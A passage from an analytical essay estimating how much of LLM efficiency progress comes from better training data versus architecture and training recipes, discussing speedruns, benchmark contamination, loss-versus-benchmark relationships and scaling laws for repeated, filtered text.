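In small models, the tested changes raised efficiency by a combined factor of only 7.9. They included replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer. Rough figures from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) bring the total to about 76×, which leaves most of the 22,000× gain unexplained.

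Their explanation is that some of the gains grow with compute. As they trained larger models, loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the Transformer's loss above the minimum falls by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To get the same 19% reduction, the LSTM needs

10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24

times as much compute. The Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

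Most other design changes had little effect on how fast loss fell as compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues built an older version of the Transformer by undoing later changes to its activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its loss fell in proportion to C^−0.089, almost as fast as the modern version's. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

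The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. Under the earlier scaling advice from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla work recommended increasing both by about the same factor. The efficiency lost by following the earlier advice therefore grows as training runs get larger.

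For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction (unrelated to Patel and Han's 3.7× for recipes), and 2.6× from changes whose effect doesn't depend on scale. These multiply to about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

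These gains also make the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. In one example, developers invent nothing new but keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more and more compute. Efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

### What the remainder says about data

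The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that better data contributed at most 3×, but consider this too uncertain to include in their total. On a log scale, a 3× gain would be about 11% of the total 22,000× gain (log 3 / log 22,000). If data explained all of the remaining 6.5×, its share would be 19%.

The remainder is very uncertain. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and used very roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to more than 50,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs stays fixed, the reconstructed total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The remainder could then be as large as 45× or disappear.

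In an earlier version of the paper, the remainder was only about 3×. One reader noted that, taken naively, this would mean data had contributed at most a factor of 3 over 11 years. The reader doubted that inference because the paper measures loss, while better data seems especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks. Alex Fogelson replied that he and his co-authors don't claim that data makes up the remainder, and certainly don't claim that it explains broader improvements in capabilities. He stressed that the relationship between loss and performance on practical tasks is not well understood. In his view, the results show that many specific changes led to different improvements that are hard to count in the same units.

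### Reconciling 11% with two thirds

The two studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023, before DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb appeared. Their limit of 3× describes the differences between most older web corpora in the DataComp-LM experiments. Patel and Han's 12.0× includes two more years of work on data, during which classifier-based filtering improved a lot.

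The two estimates also use different measures. The 22,000× total comes from perplexity scores. In an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the researchers note that their method doesn't measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics. The 3× for data comes from a study of benchmark scores. The 11% share is at best a rough guide because it compares a gain on benchmarks with a total based on perplexity. Patel and Han use benchmarks for both data and recipes, which makes their comparison more consistent but also more dependent on the choice of benchmarks.

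The largest difference is probably the starting point. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their total excludes any gain from the switch from LSTMs. The following table shows how much this matters by combining a data gain of 3× or 12× with several estimates of the design gain, assuming that the gains multiply.

| Design changes included | Gain from design | Data's share if data gave 3× | Data's share if data gave 12× |
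|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2023 Transformer, at 2023 compute | 3,360× | 12% | 23% |
| Same, but starting with an early Transformer | 9.6× | 33% | 52% |
| Patel and Han's recipes | 3.7× | 46% | 66% |
| Four later changes to the Transformer only | 1.3× | 81% | 90% |

The 9.6× in the second row is the product of 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× for the other changes. Removing the Chinchilla correction and the 2× for mixture-of-experts models leaves the 1.3× in the last row. A threefold gain from data can therefore be from 12% to 81% of the total gain, depending only on which design changes we count.

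Scale affects data's share in the same direction. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute in Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate. Gains like the Chinchilla correction are small at that scale. A 3× gain from data has a 25% share of Gundlach and colleagues' 76× total for small models, more than twice its share of the estimated total for large models. As compute grows, the gain from design rises, so data's share falls if the multiplier for data stays the same. If that multiplier also changes with scale, the share could rise or fall.

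Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000× figure, has partly accepted both conclusions. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that most software progress "might actually be due to data quality improvements", and that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes. These claims are compatible if they refer to different periods. Data accounts for a much larger share of the gain since 2019 than of the gain since 2012, which comes mostly from the switch to the Transformer. The gain since 2019 seems more relevant to forecasts of the next few years, because developers have already made the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

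### Speedruns with fixed data

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a separate estimate of progress in model design. Since everyone trains on the same text, better data can't contribute. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold improvement. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a Yale class project that lowered the record to 81.2 seconds.

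*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists some of the changes behind the earlier records, including the Muon optimizer, a different position encoding, extra connections between layers and arithmetic with fewer bits per number. Many involve how the model attends to earlier tokens.

The speedrun's 31-fold gain in under two years looks much faster than the other estimates partly because much of it came from catching up with existing research. METR classified the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6×, which is only about 1.3× a year over the 22 months.

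Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a fairer estimate by starting with the original GPT-2 in 2019, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.61 a year through 2026. Nearly all the speedrun's improvement in training time came from using fewer FLOPs. Faster software and better use of chips contributed only about 1.1× during the competition, perhaps because the starting code was already well optimised.

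A gain of 1.61× a year compounds to about 28× over seven years, while Patel and Han's rate for recipes compounds to only 4.5×. Speedrunners can optimise everything for one model size and one target, which may explain part of the difference. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. The choice of measure probably matters too, because small improvements in loss don't always show up in benchmark scores.

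Combining 28× for design with Patel and Han's 12× for data gives data a 43% share of the total gain. This is only a rough check, because it mixes loss with benchmarks and the periods differ slightly, but it suggests that data's majority share depends on using ordinary published recipes. Data may account for less than half when the comparison uses a recipe that many people have carefully optimised for a small model.

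### When the corpus can change

Gundlach also estimates the gain from data separately, using reproductions of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy has said that the largest GPT-2 model was trained on 100 billion tokens. Using the FineWeb-Edu dataset, he matched that model's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens, a gain of 3× to 4×. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, a gain of about 10× if OpenAI trained every model size on the same number of tokens.

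These gains can't all come from better text. GPT-2 probably went through its corpus about ten times, while the reproductions used mostly new text and a better balance of parameters and tokens. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone gave a gain of 2× to 4×, or around 10× when combined with better use of data. If the gain from design was about 30×, data's share would be 17% to 29% for quality alone and 40% with better use of data included. He thinks the claim that most progress comes from data is more plausible for specialised benchmarks.

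Entrants in the competition for Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) try to reach GPT-2's Core score in the shortest time on eight H100 chips, and they can change the training corpus. Karpathy calculated that the cost of reaching this score had fallen roughly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 by January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one possible breakdown: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient software and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, better data would account for 45% of the gain on a log scale. Byrnes chose these numbers to check whether his broader account is plausible and did not measure each one separately.

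One record on the leaderboard is listed only as a change of dataset. In March 2026, switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a speedup of 1.37×. The two records before it, the first from a slightly larger model with lower-precision arithmetic and the second from larger batches, gave a combined speedup of 1.10×.

| Date | Main change | Hours | Core score |
|---|---|---|---|
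| 29 January 2026 | starting point | 3.04 | 0.2585 |
| 2 February 2026 | larger model, lower-precision arithmetic | 2.91 | 0.2578 |
| 5 February 2026 | larger batches | 2.76 | 0.2602 |
| 4 March 2026 | new corpus | 2.02 | 0.2571 |

On a logarithmic scale, the new corpus accounts for 76% of the improvement over these five weeks. But the starting point already included many design improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, so fewer easy ones were left. The new record also beat the target of 0.2565 by a smaller margin than the previous record did, so some of the time saved may come from stopping closer to the target.

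## Better data, or training closer to the tests

Most of the data multipliers measured so far come from benchmark scores, and the people who built the corpora also used benchmarks to decide what to keep. Li and colleagues, for instance, used the Core score to choose their classifier and its threshold, then reported the finished corpus's results on Core. A corpus with a multiplier of 3 on those tests may or may not produce a model that is equally useful for other things with a third of the compute, depending on why the score went up.

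### Leaks, resemblance and skill

Suppose three corpora each raise a model's score on a multiple-choice science exam. One contains some of the exam's questions along with their answers. Another contains none of them but has many other multiple-choice questions, so the model learns to reply with a single letter. The last has clear explanations of science, which the model could also use in an essay or a conversation. The exam score doesn't reveal the difference, but further tests can:

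| What the corpus adds | Better on the exam | Better on new questions in the same format | Better on the same science in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | yes | no | no |
| Practice with the format | yes | yes | no |
| Knowledge of science | yes | yes | yes |

Real corpora mix these effects, since a page of solved physics problems teaches physics and also shows what exams look like.

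A small leak of test questions into the training data can look like a large saving in compute. If a model that would normally score 50% has memorised the answers to 6% of the questions, its score rises by 3 points, because it would have got half of those right anyway. If doubling the compute also adds 3 points, the leak looks like a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

Developers search their corpora for test questions, but the search can miss a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews the research on this problem. Its examples include paraphrased questions, which a search for matching text doesn't find, and training datasets derived from the benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. That is about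 5 million pairs, whereas comparing a billion web pages with the same test items would involve over 3 trillion, so comparing everything by meaning is much harder for a web corpus.

A developer can also fit a corpus to a test without including any of the test's text, by repeatedly using the same test to choose between filters. If 20 filters are equally good and each measured score has a random error of half a point, the highest score will on average be almost a point above that filter's true score. Scoring the chosen filter on a fresh test would remove this bias.

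Models seem to learn the format of a test as a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts become retrievable during pretraining in different kinds of question. Retrieval began to work after 70,000 training steps for sentence completion, 85,000 for open questions, 99,000 for multiple choice, and 868,000 for a negated form of multiple choice. So a model can have learned a fact long before it can answer a particular test's question about it.

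### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much of the apparent progress in language models comes from preparation for the tests. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer text to the corpus or choosing the data mixture by benchmark scores. They consider training on the test questions themselves cheating, but not training on the test task.

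The study covers 56 base models (models that have only been through pretraining), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them into models trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports. Moving the cutoff by a few months made little difference. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

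where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold c, a model does no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems that take several steps.

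The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, or about 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems, or 200 million tokens. Each model trained on the material three times. Counting all three passes, the multiple-choice questions add less than 0.005% to the training text of a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

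After this preparation, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot, some from random guessing to well above it, while the newer ones had gained little. The researchers also recreated the original gap by giving some of the older models one pass through the practice material, which put them 8.6 points ahead of untreated copies on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference.

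Changing the format of the questions helps to separate familiarity with the format from knowledge of the subject. In the "cloze" format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the same practice |
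|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were clearly ahead only when they had to pick an answer from a list. Leaked questions don't easily explain this, because a model that had memorised the answers to ARC or HellaSwag should also do better in the cloze format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU mostly because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

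The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of practice problems probably teach some mathematics as well as the answer format. If so, the newer models' advantage was a real skill, and the experiment shows only that the older models could acquire it with very little extra training.

Newer models may have improved in other ways even if they score the same as older ones after practice. They tend to train on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, which wastes some training compute. Yet Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute and about a ninth of the parameters. Something must have made up for the inefficient balance, and better text is one candidate. Still, the researchers found that the best adjusted scores at each level of compute had risen only about a sixth as much since November 2023 as the unadjusted scores had.

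Training on practice examples can greatly distort compute multipliers. The older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to do better than guessing on MMLU without practice, but only about 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples. Anyone who measured efficiency at that threshold would credit the examples with a multiplier of 23.

DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb-Edu on MMLU only when models had to answer by choosing a letter. The same effect probably explains this, since DCLM-Baseline's classifier favoured text that reads like an answer. Giving all of Patel and Han's models the same practice before scoring would show how much of the 12× they attribute to data remains.

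Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the adjustment takes considerable extra training, and that suitable practice material may be expensive or may not exist. If a developer has private material for some task, outsiders can't give other models the same preparation.

### The corpus sets the exchange rate between loss and test scores

Loss on ordinary text avoids the problem of question formats, but the corpus also affects how well loss predicts test performance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained in the same way, the two follow a regular curve,

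L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the E terms are the lowest losses that training on the corpus can reach, and K and κ describe the shape of the curve.

They then changed one thing at a time to see if the curve moved. Model size, context length, learning rate and the learning-rate schedule had almost no effect, and the tokenizer had a small effect. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Among models with about 420 million parameters trained on C4, the Transformer had a loss of 3.58 on general text and 4.78 on the tests, compared with 3.61 and 4.75 for Mamba.

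Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot. These are the results for the Transformer with 417 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens (the Pile here is a version without copyrighted text):

| Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on five corpora | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
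| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts general text as well as the one trained on C4, but does much better on the tests. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest average loss on text, but does worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model.

So a better architecture improves loss and test scores together, while a better corpus can also raise test scores at the same loss. This supports the use of loss in the NanoGPT speedrun, where everyone trains on the same text, but a study based on loss can miss much of the gain from data. The experiment doesn't show that data saves more compute than architecture does, because a model that reaches the same loss with less compute is also more efficient.

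FineWeb-Edu's advantage is also narrower than the averages suggest. MMLU accounts for over 80% of the gap between the models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4, whose losses on it were 2.24 and 5.33 respectively. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The MMLU loss was also strangely sensitive to model size. A FineWeb-Edu model with 365 million parameters, only slightly smaller than the one in the table, had an MMLU loss of 3.52, while its losses on the other tests hardly differed. Such a large change between models of similar size looks more like learning how to answer the questions than learning facts in 57 subjects, though the paper doesn't test this.

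### Loss on a fixed text

When loss is measured on one fixed, private text, nobody outside can train on that text, there is no question format to practise, and every model is tested on the same task. But each model in the table is best at predicting text from its own corpus, so adding code to the training mixture will lower a model's loss on an evaluation text made of computer code, just as adding Wikipedia lowered loss on WikiText.

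In a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of measurements of this kind, using text from OpenAI's internal codebase. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 2.1.

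Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, with limits that developers agree not to cross until they can monitor their models better. He acknowledges that developers use different evaluation texts and training mixtures, and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning step by step. He also notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any two models whose corpora contain different amounts of code.

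*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the 13 published models, fits two straight lines to the loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, a fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, better pretraining text did little to improve perplexity during those years, though it could have raised benchmark scores.

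The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the amount of evaluation text is small. He also mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so a model that predicts the text as well as before has a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. The 10% is a hypothetical figure, but an effect of that size would be enough to hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A tokenizer change could explain part of the flat stretch, but probably not the fall in 2026, unless the tokenizer changed again. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

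Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI saved. Converting the drop in loss into a compute saving depends on the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, which Pachocki says is unknown. As a rough illustration, suppose loss above this floor falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.093, as it did for the small modern Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.80 is then equivalent to using about 4 times the compute if the floor is 0, and about 110 times if the floor is 0.6.

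Part of that gain came from using more compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much each model used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If GPT-5.5 needed a tenth of the compute, software progress between them was tenfold by this measure, and if it needed the same amount, there was none. Tenfold progress could come from a better optimizer, better text, or simply more code in the corpus.

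The explanations offered for the fall in 2026 don't settle this. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated compute at once. Both accounts are plausible, and in both "research" could include any amount of work on data. We can't separate the effects of data and algorithms in the series without knowing each model's compute and training corpus.

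Changing the corpus in the 2020 experiment by Gao, Biderman and colleagues lowered log-perplexity on WikiText by 0.39, compared with a drop of 0.23 across OpenAI's whole series, from 0.99 to 0.76. The two figures aren't directly comparable because WikiText is harder to predict than code, but a change of corpus could matter a lot here too.

### When targeting is progress

One reply to this is that training text should be close to the tasks. Beren Millidge defines high-quality data as data aligned with what people want models to do, adding that a cynic would say "the evals". He compares the gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to the difference between a child raised in the jungle and one drilled from birth for an exam. The drilled child scores higher even if both have the same innate ability. The other child has skills that the exam doesn't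 test, and a model trained on raw web pages likewise has abilities that its tests don't measure. Millidge expects Llama 2 to contain more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, but almost nobody wants that information.

This is convincing where the test is a sample of the work itself. If people want a model that fixes bugs, and training on bug fixes lets a developer make an equally good one with a quarter of the compute, the multiplier of 4 is as real as one from a better optimizer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take a similar view, and compare preparing a model for a test to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

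It is less convincing for MMLU, because picking the letter of the right answer is not useful in itself. The test is useful as a sign of broad knowledge, and practice with the format raises the score without adding knowledge. As developers get better at preparing models for such tests, higher scores become weaker evidence of anything else.

Comparing several benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem, since developers may prepare for all of them. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 forum post, makes this point about Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores and METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete. Both of these popular measures show progress speeding up in 2024. The post suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain this, because benchmarks and models influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speedup than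 it seems.

The reply also holds only for tasks that someone has thought to target. Millidge describes developers paying experts to write out their reasoning and building copies of websites like Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. He takes the need for so much of this work as a sign that models still lack a general ability to learn. A thousand worked tax returns may help with little besides tax, whereas a better optimizer should also help with tasks nobody targeted. A multiplier measured on tax questions fairly describes progress in tax advice but would be a poor guide to how much compute the same developer needs for a model that does chemistry.

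## Filtering and repetition as training compute grows

Most of the filtering gains described so far come from training runs short enough that the filtered text didn't run out. A stricter filter raises average quality but leaves fewer tokens, which a long run has to repeat many times. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a developer who wants to train on 13 trillion must train on it ten times or add pages that the filter rejected. The compute multiplier of a strict filter therefore depends on how long the run is and how much a model still learns from text it has already seen.

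### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, and repeated the text up to 1,500 times. They then changed the Chinchilla scaling law so that repeated text counts for less:

L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

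Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R*, which their fit puts at 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses value. N′ discounts parameters in the same way, with a constant of 5.3, once the model is larger than the ideal size for U tokens. L, E, A, B, α and β mean the same as in the original law.

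The formula comes from assuming that each pass through the text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. With R* = 15.4, the value falls by about 6% per pass. Four epochs are then as good as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 epochs are as good as 10.6 times as much, and no number of epochs is as good as more than 16.4 times as much. In one direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

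Newer measurements are less favourable to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with single-epoch runs of the same model size, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. A second epoch was almost as good as fresh text. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one at about

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. This is about 5.5 epochs at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and 10.6 epochs at a ratio of 300. In the 2023 formula, the same point comes only after about 25 epochs.

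The older formula also can't represent a run in which repetition does harm, because D′ never falls below U. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Several laws from 2026 allow for this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, and find that strong weight decay cuts it by about 70%. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text.)

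The best number of epochs also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the corpus grew in proportion to the model. This is a drawback for strict filtering, because a developer who trains ever larger models on one small corpus needs more passes over the data but can benefit from fewer.

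### An example with two filters

None of these formulas has a term for quality, so comparing two filters requires an assumption. Suppose a crawl has 1 trillion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best 10%, or 100 billion tokens, and a loose one keeps the best 50%, or 500 billion. Suppose also that a token of the strictly filtered text is worth two average tokens of the loosely filtered text when a model first reads it (an invented figure). With R* = 15.4, a run of 1 trillion tokens makes ten passes over the strict corpus, which is worth

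2 × [100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4))] ≈ 1,560

billion fresh tokens of the loosely filtered kind. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Training tokens | Epochs, strict filter | Worth (billions) | Epochs, loose filter | Worth (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 200 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1,560 | 2 | 980 |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 3,040 | 8 | 3,310 |
| 8 trillion | 80 | 3,260 | 16 | 5,290 |

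The loose filter becomes the better choice at about 3.4 trillion tokens. That threshold would fall to 1.8 trillion if the strict text were worth only 1.5 times as much as the loose text, and rise to about 7 trillion if it were worth three times as much. The threshold is even more sensitive to R*. Setting R* to 2.8 puts the half-value point at 5.5 epochs, as Chai and Xiong found for 20 tokens per parameter, and lowers the threshold to about 0.7 trillion tokens.

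A developer can use more than one filter, though. The strict corpus makes up a fifth of the loose one, so the other four fifths must be worth 0.75 per token for the average to be 1. With R* = 15.4, another pass over the strict corpus is worth more than 0.75 per token until the model has repeated it about 15 times. The best plan is therefore to train on the strict corpus alone in runs of up to 1.6 trillion tokens, and to mix in the rest of the loose corpus only in longer runs.

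### Tests on images and text

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this switch in image-text models, which learn to match pictures with their captions. The experiments started with 128 million pairs from the web. When models trained on 128 million samples, a standard filter that keeps 10% of the pairs gave 7.5% higher accuracy than no filter. After more than 450 million samples, when models trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool was better.

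They also split the pool into tenths by quality and measured how fast each tenth lost its usefulness with repetition. After the fourth epoch, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass. They used these measurements to predict the best filter for longer runs without training on every combination. For one quality score, they predicted that it would be best to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

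The direction of this result probably applies to language models too, but the number of epochs may not. Image-text training compares each picture with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that the switch could come much later with a larger pool.

For text, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that strict filtering holds up better. They compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, a corpus about ten times larger that has passed simple rules but no quality classifier. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat a single epoch of RefinedWeb at several levels of compute, as long as they increased the weight decay. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. These are the Core scores for DCLM-Baseline:

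| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

How strict a filter can be depends partly on the training recipe. A comparison that leaves weight decay at its usual value would understate the value of the strict corpus at ten epochs by more than 3 points. But RefinedWeb was at a disadvantage because the model read it only once. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat very many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

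They also tried repeating individual documents according to their quality. When they needed only 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, the best method was to take one copy of each of the best documents. In a second test, the pool had 280 billion tokens with many duplicates. Sampling from it without changing the duplicates gave a Core score of 34.1. Keeping about three copies of each of the better documents gave 40.4, and giving the best documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer gave 41.2. Nearly all of the gain came from controlling the duplicates. The last 0.8 points could be noise, so the experiment is only weak evidence for varying the number of copies by quality.

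Researchers don't yet agree on which kinds of text are most useful to repeat. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of repetitions is higher for text on which models reach a lower loss. But Chai and Xiong, who trained on one source at a time, found that the more predictable sources lost value faster when repeated.

### Whether large models can absorb poor text

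Patel and Han, who attributed a 12× gain to data in their experiment, suspect that the gain would be smaller for larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so learning from junk leaves less of it for useful data. A large model may have enough capacity to learn from all the data and still pick out the useful part.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides the most direct test. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, ranging from a simple English-language check to the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, which kept 2.1% of the sample. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version until further training stopped helping or they reached their compute limit, then compared the best loss on three other collections of web and synthetic text. For models with 15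 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely to beat most of the filtered versions however long training ran, but for models with 330 million or more, it eventually beat all five.

Even deliberately added junk did little harm. Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters performed better with them than without them. Shuffled pages still contain some information, since "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other. The larger models also lost little when trained on strings of random letters, which contain no information, because they learned to recognise them. Mohri and colleagues expect real damage from text that looks reliable but is wrong, such as many pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check of Common Crawl pages related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many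 pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

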